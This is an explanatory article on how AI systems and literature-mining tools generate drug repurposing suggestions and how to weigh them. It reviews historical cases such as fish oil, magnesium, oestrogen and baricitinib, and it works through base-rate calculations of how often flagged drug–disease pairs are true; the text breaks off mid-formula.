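# Vetting AI-suggested treatments and causal links drawn from the medical literature

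## How AI systems turn published papers into treatment suggestions

Drug repurposing means finding a new medical use for an existing drug. Sildenafil, sold as Viagra, started out as a treatment for angina, became a drug for erectile dysfunction and now also treats a rare lung disease in children. *Every Cure* (Marrs-Riggs and Roche, 2025), an interview with the physician David Fajgenbaum, gives it as one example among many. Fajgenbaum nearly died of Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder, and then helped find his own repurposed treatment, a drug originally meant to prevent organ transplant rejection, according to 6abc's *Overheard with Ajay Raju featuring Dr. David Fajgenbaum* (2026).

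Repurposing an approved drug is attractive because it is fast. Doctors already know the drug's usual doses and side effects, and they may lawfully prescribe it off-label, meaning for a disease, population or dose that its label (the official prescribing information) does not cover. But doctors can also act on a wrong idea about an approved drug the same day, without the safeguard of the years of testing that a new molecule normally needs before it reaches patients.

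AI systems now produce millions of suggestions, meaning drug–disease pairs or causal links put forward without direct clinical proof. Evidence is an observation of what happened when somebody gave the drug to cells, animals or people. Computing a score from old papers adds no new observations, however many papers go into the calculation. Evidence comes in grades, which can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest.

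| Rung | What somebody has observed | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Association in text | Papers mention the drug and the disease, or something that links them, together unusually often | The papers may report no effect, or harm |
| Proposed mechanism | Separate findings connect the drug to the disease through a gene, protein or process | Nobody has tested the whole chain |
| Cell experiment | The drug changes diseased cells in a dish | A safe dose may never reach that concentration in the body |
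| Animal experiment | The drug helps animals with a version of the disease | The human disease may work differently |
| Single patients | One or a few people improved after taking it | They might have improved anyway |
| Observational study | People who took the drug did better than people who did not | The groups may have differed from the start |
| Randomised trial | Chance decided who took the drug, and the treated group did better | The trial may be small, short or unlike ordinary practice |

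Most suggestions start on the bottom two rungs, but some lead a reader to papers on much higher ones. Every Cure, the nonprofit that Fajgenbaum co-founded, sorts its candidates by how much evidence they have. In the interview with Marrs-Riggs and Roche, Fajgenbaum describes "frontier explorers", which still need laboratory work, "clinical gems", which have early laboratory data but need trials, and "unsung heroes", which have trial data but which too few doctors use.

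### Swanson's ABC method

The idea of mining papers for treatments is older than modern AI. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two groups of papers whose authors did not seem to read each other's work. One group reported that fish oil (A) lowers blood viscosity (B), so that blood flows more easily. The other reported that blood viscosity tends to be high in people with Raynaud's disease (C), whose fingers and toes turn white and numb in the cold. Since A affects B and B is linked to C, A might help with C. Swanson proposed fish oil for Raynaud's disease, which no paper had done before, and clinicians later tested the idea in patients.

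Literature-based discovery infers an unstated link by joining findings from separate published papers. Swanson did this by reading the papers, while later software mostly counts words. *SKiM-GPT* (Freeman, Millikin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, Serial KinderMiner. A user supplies lists of diseases, genes and drugs. The program searches for those exact terms in the abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and counts how often two terms appear in the same abstract. It then uses Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability of so much overlap by chance. If a disease and a drug each overlap significantly with the same gene, the program lists the three as a hit.

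A few shared abstracts are enough to produce a hit. Suppose that a drug appears in 1,000 of PubMed's 37 million abstracts and a gene in 10,000. By chance alone, the two would appear together in about 0.27 abstracts. Five shared abstracts would be roughly a one-in-100,000 event, and the program would rightly flag the overlap as significant. But all five might report that the drug has no effect on the gene. The count also doesn't show the direction of an effect, so a substance that thickened blood would score as well for Raynaud's disease as one that thinned it.

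Extraction can go wrong before any counting starts. "AHR" can mean the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, a gene, or the adjusted hazard ratio, a statistic that appears in thousands of clinical papers. One hit that Freeman and colleagues knew to be false joined diabetes to an HIV drug through AHR. The joining step also adds false positives, because a search that accepts any of about 19,000 human genes as the middle term gives each drug–disease pair about 19,000 chances to connect.

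The same team added a language model to clean up the list. A small model discards irrelevant abstracts, and a larger one reads the rest and scores the hypothesis from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported). On 14 hypotheses, its scores agreed closely with those of four experts (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is encouraging only about how the model reads abstracts, because the test didn't measure whether any of the drugs works. The four experts were also co-authors, and two of them had picked the hypotheses. The filter let through 8 of the 24 irrelevant abstracts in its test set, which the team accepted in order to lose almost no relevant ones.

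### Scoring every pair in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database of entities, such as drugs, genes and diseases, joined by labelled links. Each label records how two entities are related, such as a drug *inhibits* a protein or *treats* a disease, rather than only that they are mentioned together. Fajgenbaum gives the example of interleukin-6, a signalling protein that is elevated in Castleman disease. The graph has one entry for the protein, one for the disease, and a link between them.

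Every Cure's MATRIX platform uses such a graph to score about 4,000 drugs against 18,000 diseases. A full run produces some 75 million scores and takes about 17 hours, down from roughly 100 days at the start. These are the usual public figures, but others differ. Every Cure's *Matrix Project* puts the output at about 60 million pairs, while Every Cure's *Public Data Releases* lists about 1,800 drugs and 22,000 diseases, which would make about 40 million pairs. A rank such as 5,000th is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs were scored.

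The pipeline first merges large graphs that other groups have built. Software maps each entity to one standard identifier and removes duplicates. An embedding step then turns every entity into a list of numbers, so that entities with similar descriptions or similar neighbours get similar lists. One method that Every Cure describes takes random walks along the graph's links and treats entities that appear on the same walks as close.

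A classifier then trains on pairs of these lists. Every Cure's *Modelling* sets out three classes. "Treat" pairs are known indications. "Not treat" pairs are contraindications, where a doctor should avoid the drug. "Unknown" pairs come from taking a true pair and swapping in a random drug or disease. For any pair it meets afterwards, the model gives three numbers that satisfy

treat score + not-treat score + unknown score = 1.

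Because the random swaps could skew the result, Every Cure trains models on several draws and combines them. It applies the final version, trained on all the known pairs, to the whole matrix, and physicians examine the output. ARPA-H, the US health research agency that backs the project, plans to move at least 30 of the top candidates into laboratory and clinical validation, according to its *MATRIX*.

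A high treat score means, in effect, that the pair resembles pairs that medicine already accepts. ARPA-H refers to the "probability of efficacy", and Fajgenbaum to the likelihood that each drug treats each disease. On its download page, Every Cure says more carefully that the scores indicate "biological plausibility, not repurposing potential". This wording is right, since the software makes the three numbers add up to 1 and their size depends on how many random pairs the designers put into training.

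Errors enter Every Cure's graph early, through its sources. According to Every Cure's *First-level Knowledge Sources*, one of these, RTX-KG2, contains SemMedDB, a collection of relations that software extracted from PubMed abstracts. Such extraction produces many wrong or uninformative relations. *Drug Repurposing for COVID-19 via Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020), which used SemMedDB together with papers on the coronavirus, had to filter statements such as "Operative Surgical Procedures-TREATS-Woman" out of a graph of 20 million relations. Every Cure tracks where its relations come from and whether a person asserted them or a text-mining program produced them. Its dashboard lists about 81 million relations in the graph, of which 3.5 million lack this information.

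The software can also give two different diseases the same identifier, which links each disease to the other's drugs. A few of the random "unknown" pairs are presumably real treatments that nobody has discovered, and training teaches the model to give them low scores. Every Cure accepts this because the vast majority of the pairs are unrelated.

At the ranking stage some drugs score well against nearly everything. Every Cure's *Deep dive* calls them "frequent flyers" and measures them with an entropy score:

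Drug-Entropy@n = −Σ p(d) log p(d),

where p(d) is the share of the top n pairs that involve drug d, and the base of the logarithm is the number of drugs. If one drug fills the whole top of the list, the result is 0; if all drugs share it equally, it is 1. With 1,800 drugs and a top list split evenly among only ten of them, it comes to about 0.31. For someone vetting a suggestion there is a simple check here: look up how the same drug scores for unrelated diseases.

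A high accuracy score can also mislead. A common measure, AUROC, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Every Cure explains that a score of 0.9 means a true pair lands, on average, a tenth of the way down the list. In a matrix of 75 million pairs, about 7.5 million would rank ahead of it.

Errors can enter last in the explanation. *KGML-xDTD* (2022), the model behind Every Cure's early work, predicts treatments and describes a mechanism for each as a path through the graph from drug to disease. A reviewer can check the path link by link, but the existence of a path means very little. Every Cure reports on the same dashboard that all the graph's core entities are connected, directly or indirectly, so some chain of relations runs from practically any drug to any disease.

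### Agents that search, propose, criticise and rank

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, don't need a fixed list of pairs or a graph. An "agent" here is a language model with a standing instruction and access to tools such as web search. A multi-agent system passes text between several agents. Two such systems appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026: Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from the AI research organisation FutureHouse.

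A Co-Scientist run starts with a goal in plain language. In one example from *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), scientists asked for an existing drug that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and stop a particular line of leukaemia cells from multiplying, along with concentrations to test. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the steps that follow. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into tasks. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, a proximity agent groups similar ones, and a reflection agent reviews them for correctness and novelty. A ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs by simulating a debate about their merits, and the winner of each debate gains points under the Elo rating system used in chess. An evolution agent combines and rewrites the highest-ranked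 hypotheses, and a meta-review agent collects the findings from the debates and writes the final proposal. The cycle repeats many times, and most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases.

Robin starts with little more than the name of a disease. For dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, it searched for causes and chose to focus on phagocytosis, the process by which retinal cells clear away debris. It then proposed an experiment and drugs that might boost the process. People did the laboratory work, an agent named Finch analysed the data, and Robin used the results to suggest follow-up studies. According to *Eye on AI*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), FutureHouse estimated that Robin cut the time needed to reach a testable plan from more than 300 hours to under two.

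With both systems, human experts chose which suggestions to test. Three of the five Co-Scientist drugs tested in the laboratory acted against leukaemia cells, and that result reflects the experts' judgement as well as the quality of the software.

Language models make a different kind of extraction error. They can misreport a paper or cite one that does not exist, a tendency Google's team calls "intrinsic" to the technology. The results they find are also skewed, because journals publish successes more readily than failures. According to Clinical Laboratory International, both *Nature* papers call for better access to negative and unpublished results. Language models also join findings in free prose, so a step that no paper supports can go unnoticed between two that are well documented.

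The tournament only ranks hypotheses against each other, so even the winner may be poor. Debate also favours the hypothesis that is easier to argue for. Since the debaters and the judge are all built on Gemini, they may well share the same mistaken beliefs. The process can also miss basic requirements. KIRA6, one of the "completely novel" leukaemia candidates that Gottweis and colleagues list, is a laboratory compound that doctors cannot prescribe.

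Explanations need the most suspicion, because language models produce fluent reasons with references more easily than anything else. Freeman and colleagues point out that a model may base its assessment of a hypothesis on its training data while appearing to rely on the abstracts it was given. The references can then be real and relevant even though the conclusion didn't come from them.

Both published systems ran on models that are now old. Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Google released the Co-Scientist preprint in February 2025, fifteen months before the *Nature* paper. By December 2026 the three companies' strongest public models were Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes in reading papers, but the laboratory results came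 from the old ones. Google is opening a version of Co-Scientist to individual researchers, and Google DeepMind identifies the model only as "Gemini" in its announcement. Anyone who gets a suggestion from such a tool should record the date and, if they can find it, the model version.

Some designers now combine the two methods. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes a robotic biology system that takes proteins implicated in a disease, finds them in a knowledge graph and uses three neural networks to predict which drugs might act on them. Only drugs picked by at least two of the networks go forward, and a language model then ranks them for plausibility. The vote guards against one network's errors, but not against mistakes in the graph that all three rely on. The software also scales the scores separately for each protein, giving the best candidate 1 and the worst 0, so a drug can get a full score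 even when all the candidates for that protein are weak. A reviewer can detect this because the system keeps the path, evidence, critiques and scores behind each drug.

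## What became of earlier suggestions from the literature

The newest systems have little clinical record yet, but people have published suggestions of this kind since 1986, long enough for some to have reached patients. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) reviewed the first ten years and listed seven hypotheses they had drawn from pairs of medical literatures. They had built a program called Arrowsmith that took two sets of article titles, removed some 5,000 uninformative words and listed the words both sets shared. A person then read the papers and decided whether the shared words meant anything.

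The two wrote that medical researchers had since corroborated several of the seven suggestions. For treating patients, at most two have been corroborated, and both cases need qualifying.

### Fish oil, magnesium and arginine

Two years after Swanson published his fish oil prediction, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported a trial of 32 people with Raynaud's, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned patients to take either 12 capsules of fish oil a day or olive oil, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson cited the first short report of this trial as support for the whole method.

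The result was weaker than its later reputation. Among people with primary Raynaud's, which isn't caused by another disease, blood-vessel spasm eased in 5 of 11 who took fish oil and 1 of 9 who took olive oil, according to PeaceHealth's consumer guide *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. People whose Raynaud's came from another disease, such as scleroderma, got no benefit.

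The Albany doctors also had their own reason for trying fish oil, which was that its fatty acids help blood vessels cope with a shortage of blood, so they may well have reached the idea without Swanson. No large trial seems to have followed. *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, a much later review of Raynaud's, cites only the Albany trial for fish oil.

A careful reader could have foreseen one of these problems in 1986. The name "Raynaud's" covers two groups of patients. In one group, disease has often damaged the blood vessels, and thinner blood would not repair that damage. It is worth checking that the patients in the underlying papers have the same form of the disease as the patient who might take the drug.

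In 1988 Swanson proposed that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine, based on eleven indirect connections. One was that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of altered activity that crosses the brain's surface and may be involved in migraine attacks. Another was that researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, and other researchers had associated epilepsy with migraine. By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser could cite more than a dozen research groups that had since reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or an improvement when patients took it. These are very different findings, because people with migraine may have low magnesium even if supplements don't help their headaches.

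Two placebo-controlled trials tested magnesium for preventing migraine in 1996, with conflicting results. In a trial by Peikert and colleagues, 81 patients took 600 mg of magnesium or a placebo every day for 12 weeks. By the last month, attacks had fallen by 42% with magnesium and by 16% with placebo. Pfaffenrath and colleagues tested a different magnesium salt at a somewhat lower dose in 69 patients. Ten of 35 patients responded to magnesium, compared with 10 of 34 on placebo, and the team stopped the trial early. In 2012 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine. This modest result is the best among Swanson's own suggestions.

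Eleven connections are weaker evidence than they seem, because magnesium takes part in hundreds of the body's reactions and a patient searcher could connect it to almost any disease. Swanson and Smalheiser proposed it again in 1994, this time for neurological disease in general, because magnesium ions help to control a kind of overstimulation that can kill nerve cells. The closest large tests were trials of intravenous magnesium for stroke, and neither IMAGES, with about 2,600 patients, nor FAST-MAG, with 1,700, showed any improvement in patients' recovery. Like Every Cure's "frequent flyers", magnesium scores well partly because it has so many connections.

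In a less well-known case, Swanson inferred in 1990 that swallowing the amino acid arginine might raise blood levels of somatomedin C, a hormone now called IGF-I. He reasoned that infusing arginine into a vein releases growth hormone, which in turn raises somatomedin C. The weak point was already visible in the source papers, because swallowed arginine may not have the same effect as infused arginine. Corpas, Blackman and colleagues tested an oral mixture of arginine and lysine, another amino acid, in a small group of older men. The title of their 1993 paper gives the result: *Oral arginine-lysine does not increase growth hormone or insulin-like growth factor-I in old men*.

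### Indomethacin and oestrogen in Alzheimer's disease

Later papers often list Swanson and Smalheiser's two Alzheimer's hypotheses among the field's discoveries. Swanson and Smalheiser did not propose either treatment, though anyone who reads only the list will assume that they did.

By 1996 doctors already had some reason to hope that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, protected against Alzheimer's disease. In a letter to the journal *Neurology*, Swanson and Smalheiser warned that the drug might make patients' thinking worse. It has anticholinergic activity, meaning that it can interfere with acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that people with Alzheimer's already lack.

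The hope came partly from a small trial. Rogers, Kirby and colleagues (1993), in *Clinical trial of indomethacin in Alzheimer's disease*, gave patients the drug or a placebo for six months. Scores on a set of cognitive tests rose by 1.3% with indomethacin and fell by 8.4% with placebo. But Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, later re-examined the study and found no significant difference on any of the individual tests. It also found that 10 of 24 patients on indomethacin and 6 of 20 on placebo had dropped out, so the percentages describe only the 28 who finished. If the patients who felt worst on the drug dropped out, the remaining group would look better than it should.

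Later trials did not support either the hoped-for benefit of indomethacin or the warning that it might harm cognition. In 2008 de Jong and colleagues reported on 51 patients who took indomethacin or a placebo for a year. Both groups declined, and the small difference in favour of the drug could easily have been chance. The prevention trial ADAPT tested two related drugs, naproxen and celecoxib, in about 2,500 older people with a family history of Alzheimer's, and neither prevented the disease. Nobody has run a trial large enough to settle whether indomethacin itself harms cognition.

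The oestrogen case is different because the Arrowsmith software supplied an explanation for a link that other people had already reported. Smalheiser and Swanson (1996), in *Linking Estrogen to Alzheimers-Disease*, started from population studies in which women who took oestrogen developed Alzheimer's less often. They used Arrowsmith to look for reasons and picked out oestrogen's antioxidant activity as especially promising. A year later the link looked stronger. Relias Media's *Another New Study on Estrogen and Alzheimer's Disease* summarises a Johns Hopkins study that followed women for up to 16 years, in which oestrogen users had a 54% lower risk of Alzheimer's.

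Mulnard and colleagues then reported in 2000 that a year of oestrogen did not help women who already had mild to moderate Alzheimer's, in a trial of 120 women. The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study tested prevention in women aged 65 or over. In one part of the study, 4,532 women took oestrogen with a progestin, or a placebo, for about four years on average. Doctors diagnosed probable dementia in 40 women on hormones and 21 on placebo, roughly double the risk, or about 23 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. In the other part, 2,947 women who had had a hysterectomy took oestrogen alone or a placebo. Doctors diagnosed probable dementia in 28 women on oestrogen and 19 on placebo. This difference could be due to chance, but it was in the same direction.

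Some researchers still argue that hormones might protect women who start them around menopause, which the Memory Study didn't test. But a woman of 70 who began treatment in 1997 because of the population studies and a plausible mechanism would probably have raised her risk. The mechanism, antioxidant activity, was real, but women of that age got no benefit for it to explain. Biology offers so many mechanisms that people who look for one to explain an effect will usually find one, whether or not the effect exists.

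### Baricitinib for COVID-19

The field's strongest success came in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, used its drug-discovery knowledge graph to look for approved drugs that might keep the new coronavirus out of lung cells. They chose to target AAK1, a protein that helps cells take in material from outside, including viruses. The graph held 378 compounds that inhibit AAK1. Of these, 47 were approved for some medical use, and six of those 47 bound the protein strongly.

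Several of the six were cancer drugs, which the team set aside because of their side effects and the high doses a patient would need. That left baricitinib, a once-daily pill for rheumatoid arthritis. An ordinary dose puts enough of it in the blood to inhibit AAK1. Baricitinib also blocks the JAK enzymes, which pass on inflammatory signals, so it might reduce inflammation in the lungs too. Richardson, Griffin and colleagues published the idea in *The Lancet* in early February 2020 and asked for a trial.

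Researchers did much of this work. They chose the question, judged the side effects and checked the dose, and the software let them do this in days. BenevolentAI's later account is titled *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19*, and "expert-augmented" is a fair description.

Favalli and colleagues, who were rheumatologists, raised a serious objection at the time. Blocking JAK also weakens interferon, one of the body's main defences against viruses. Doctors already knew that baricitinib raised the risk of infections. In theory the drug could have helped or harmed patients, and nobody could have worked out which by reading more.

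Three large randomised trials in hospital patients answered the question.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Deaths within 28 days | Other main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 (2020) | 1,033 | Baricitinib or placebo, both with the antiviral remdesivir | 5.1% against 7.8% | Median recovery in 7 days against 8 |
| COV-BARRIER (2021) | 1,525 | Baricitinib or placebo, both with usual care | 8% against 13% | Worsened or died: 27.8% against 30.5% |
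| RECOVERY (2022) | 8,156 | Usual care with or without baricitinib | 12.4% against 13.6% | Deaths were the main outcome |

The first two trials leave room for doubt when considered separately. ACTT-2 met its main goal, but baricitinib shortened recovery by only one day, and the difference in deaths was within the range of chance. The gain was much larger in patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask, who recovered in 10 days with baricitinib and 18 without it. COV-BARRIER missed its main goal, which combined death with needing more breathing support, although far fewer patients on baricitinib died. RECOVERY, the British trial that had earlier shown no benefit from hydroxychloroquine in hospital patients, was big enough to measure the effect on deaths directly. In that trial, baricitinib saved roughly one life for every 80 patients treated, most of whom were already taking steroids.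 The RECOVERY team also pooled nine trials of baricitinib and similar drugs, with almost 12,000 patients, and found that the drugs reduced the death rate by about a fifth.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed emergency use of baricitinib with remdesivir in November 2020. It fully approved baricitinib in May 2022 for hospitalised adults who need oxygen or a ventilator, 27 months after the *Lancet* letter that proposed the drug.

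It is less clear whether baricitinib works for the reason that led BenevolentAI to it. The steroid dexamethasone and the arthritis drug tocilizumab also reduce COVID-19 deaths, by restraining the immune system rather than by keeping the virus out of cells. Most of baricitinib's benefit probably comes from the same effect, so the AAK1 search may have found the right drug for a partly wrong reason. This did not matter for the approval, because the trials measured whether patients lived, but it would matter a great deal to someone using the AAK1 theory to choose the next drug.

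Other groups searched the same literature that year with less success. *Drug Repurposing for COVID-19 via Knowledge Graph Completion* highlighted paclitaxel, metoclopramide, oxymatrine, a laboratory compound called SB 203580 and a blood protein. None became an accepted treatment for COVID-19.

### Ninety-one published use cases

Lardos, Aghaebrahimian and colleagues (2022) made the nearest thing to a census of literature-based discoveries, in *Computational Literature-based Discovery for Natural Products Research*. They searched for biomedical papers that reported such discoveries and found 57, with 91 use cases in total. A use case can be one predicted relationship or a group of similar ones from the same paper. Sixteen use cases were about repurposing drugs and four were about drug interactions.

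The review counts a predicted relationship as a "discovery" whether or not it is true, so 91 is not the number of successes. It is not the number of attempts either, because the reviewers counted only the predictions that each paper chose to highlight and left out the long lists underneath. Many of the 91 were also rediscoveries, since the developers wanted to show that their software could find something already known.

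Earlier suggestions led to very little testing. The review covers 21 predictions about four natural products or their derivatives: the cancer drugs paclitaxel and docetaxel, curcumin from turmeric, and capsaicin from chilli. It describes no clinical trial prompted by any of them. Where it calls a prediction valid, the evidence usually already existed. For example, one system suggested paclitaxel for psoriasis, and its developer then found in the literature that doctors had already tried it, with good results. The same system suggested curcumin for cystic fibrosis, although early clinical trials had so far been negative.

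Some predictions were new when they appeared. In 2004 Srinivasan and Libbus proposed curcumin for Crohn's disease, retinal diseases and spinal cord disorders. Two small trials in Crohn's disease followed in 2020. One found that a more absorbable form of curcumin eased symptoms, but in the other, curcumin did no better than placebo at preventing relapse after surgery. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes another group's proposal to use thalidomide for hepatitis C, myasthenia gravis, acute pancreatitis and a form of gastritis. The drug's US label still doesn't cover any of these conditions.

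Lardos and colleagues also noticed that four of the six natural products that came up most often (curcumin, capsaicin, genistein and quercetin) are pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS. These compounds tend to give positive readings in many kinds of laboratory tests, often without acting on the intended target. Each reading can lead to a paper, which gives software another link to find. Curcumin is also poorly absorbed into the bloodstream when swallowed, and a chemist could have raised both points in a few minutes.

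### Testing new systems on old successes

Because so few predictions reach a trial, most developers have tested their software by checking whether it can reproduce Swanson's findings. They give the program only papers published before, say, 1988, ask it about migraine and see how high magnesium ranks in the list. Bekhuis observed in 2006 that evaluation "almost always entails replicating Swanson's earliest findings". Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, made the same complaint and called the field "built on sand".

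Moreau argues that a handful of examples can't represent all the discoveries a system might make, just as medicine would not accept a treatment on the evidence of a few patients. Because developers are not blinded to the right answer, they can also tune the program towards it without meaning to. Moreau adds that fish oil and magnesium were not a neutral sample, because Swanson suffered from both Raynaud's and migraine. I don't think that counts against the predictions themselves, which anyone could test, but it does make them unrepresentative of what a program might find across 18,000 diseases.

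Pyysalo, Baker and colleagues (2018) report such a test in *LION LBD*. They tested whether their program for cancer biology could rediscover five of Swanson and Smalheiser's pairs. It did, but how well depended on the scoring formula. The team tried 48 combinations, and the median rank of the right answer ranged from 5th to 41,837th. With so many formulas and only five answers, some formula was bound to look good. The team chose its default setting partly on a second set of five cancer discoveries, which helps a little, but it had narrowed that set down from 50 candidates by keeping those that a program of this kind could have found.

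Two of the five older pairs were Alzheimer's with indomethacin and Alzheimer's with oestrogen. The team removed every paper that mentioned both halves of a pair, so the program had to rediscover links that doctors were already discussing in 1996. The test also ignored whether a drug helped or harmed. A program would have passed if it ranked indomethacin highly as a treatment for Alzheimer's, although the original letter was a warning of harm, or if it recommended oestrogen for prevention, regardless of the Memory Study's results.

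A newer method, time slicing, avoids the shortage of examples. Developers pick a cut-off year and check whether the program can predict which terms will first appear together in later papers. This gives thousands of test cases, but Moreau notes that most are meaningless. For example, a program would earn credit for predicting that Ebola virus and professional burnout would appear together, as they now do in the literature. Careful reading by experts doesn't fully solve the problem either. Moreau recalls three "discoveries" that another team had described in detail and that had passed peer review. A letter to the journal later showed that they were not discoveries.

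### Why there is no reliable hit rate

Four of the seven suggestions from 1986 to 1996, those about fish oil, magnesium for migraine, arginine and indomethacin, predicted or clearly implied that giving people the substance would have a particular effect. No trial has been large enough to settle whether the warning about indomethacin was right, which leaves three. If fish oil and magnesium both count as correct, the success rate is 67%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. If one small trial is not enough evidence, fish oil no longer counts as correct and the rate falls to 33%, with an interval from about 1% to 91%.

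Even those intervals depend on the three being a fair sample, which they are not. Swanson chose them by hand and published the ones he found convincing. Later developers highlighted their best predictions from lists that could be very long. One LION LBD search returned 137,522 candidates. If a team generates 1,000 suggestions, publishes ten and sees eight confirmed, it can truthfully report a success rate of 80%. Nobody has checked the other 990, so only 0.8% of the whole list is known to be right.

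Expert opinion can't show how many suggestions turn out to be right. Pyysalo and colleagues checked 50 of their program's suggestions by hand and judged 17 of them, or 34%, to be potential new connections. This measures how often a suggestion looks interesting to a biologist. They also tested one idea, that arsenic raises levels of an enzyme called autotaxin, and confirmed it in cells. But one experiment on a question they had picked themselves is little evidence about the rest of the list.

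Baricitinib shows that a suggestion from a knowledge graph can lead to a treatment that saves lives. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody kept a full list of the drugs that software proposed for COVID-19 and followed each one up. Even a well-measured success rate for Arrowsmith, which compared words in titles, would not apply to a language model that reads whole papers. To measure the rate for a current system, someone would have to publish its complete, dated list of ranked suggestions, test all of the top candidates or a random sample of them, and report every failure.

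## Turning a system's score into a probability

Few systems come with a measured success rate, but nearly all give a score. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes TxGNN, a neural network that scores 7,957 drugs against 17,080 diseases. One of its suggestions was amyl nitrite, an old angina drug, for a rare genetic disorder in which the kidneys retain too much water. The pair scored 0.995 out of 1, but amyl nitrite ranked only fifth among drugs for that disorder. The team supported the suggestion with a chain of reasoning through two genes and heart failure, and reported no patient who had taken the drug for the disorder.

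On reasonable assumptions, amyl nitrite's score of 0.995 means about a 2% chance that it works, rather than 99.5%, mostly because true pairs are so rare.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a system flags every drug-disease pair that scores above some threshold. Call a pair true if the drug would do more good than harm in typical patients with the disease. Four counts describe the result: true pairs flagged (true positives, TP), false pairs flagged (false positives, FP), true pairs missed (false negatives, FN) and false pairs left unflagged (true negatives, TN).

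| Quantity | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all candidate pairs that are true, before any test | (TP + FN) / all pairs |
| Sensitivity | Share of true pairs that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | Share of false pairs that the system leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged pairs that are true | TP / (TP + FP) |
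| False discovery rate | Share of flagged pairs that are false | FP / (TP + FP) |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | How much a flag multiplies the odds that a pair is true | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) |

Suppose a matrix has 75 million pairs, about the size of Every Cure's. For illustration, assume a base rate of 1 true pair in 10,000, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | True pairs | False pairs | Total |
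|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | about 75,000 | about 81,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,500 | about 74.9 million | about 74.9 million |
| Total | 7,500 | about 75 million | 75 million |

Only 6,000 of the 81,000 flagged pairs are true, so the positive predictive value is 7.4%. The system wrongly flags just one false pair in a thousand, yet about 93% of its flags are wrong, because there are 10,000 times as many false pairs as true ones. The general formula is

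positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

It is often easier to work in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after a result = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

Before the flag, the odds are 1 to 9,999. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.001 = 800, which is very large by medical standards, and it raises the odds to 0.08, a probability of 7.4%, as before. This is an average over all flagged pairs, so the probability should be higher for pairs near the top of the list and lower for those just over the threshold.

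Suppose an independent test has a likelihood ratio of 10, such as a laboratory experiment that comes out positive for 80% of true pairs and 8% of false ones. A positive result raises the odds from 0.08 to 0.8, which is a probability of 44%, so the suggestion is still slightly more likely to be false than true. A second independent result of the same strength would raise the probability to 89%.

Independence matters here because a second program that reads the same papers will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose it agrees with 95% of the first program's true flags and 90% of its false ones. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and raises the probability that a flag is true only from 7.4% to 7.8%. Rereading the papers is more useful for ruling suggestions out, for example when a reader finds that a cited paper reports no effect.

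### How rare are true pairs?

The probability that a system's suggestion is correct depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value is 44% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.8% at 1 in 100,000.

Known treatments offer a rough guide. TxGNN's graph contains 9,388 of them among some 136 million possible pairs, or about 1 in 14,500. *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* (Polanco and Newman, 2025) compiles a network of 2,620 drugs and 1,669 diseases with 8,946 known treatments, or about 1 in 490 possible pairs. The number of treatments is nearly the same in both, but the rates differ thirtyfold because TxGNN's graph includes experimental drugs and thousands of diseases that have no treatment.

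Neither figure is quite the right base rate. Counting undiscovered treatments would raise both, but someone looking for new uses has to exclude the known treatments first, and most of the remaining candidates may not work. I would do the calculation with at least two base rates a factor of ten apart and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

The same reasoning explains the score of 0.995. TxGNN combines the numbers that describe the drug, the disease and the relation "indication" into a single total, x, and converts it with

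score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

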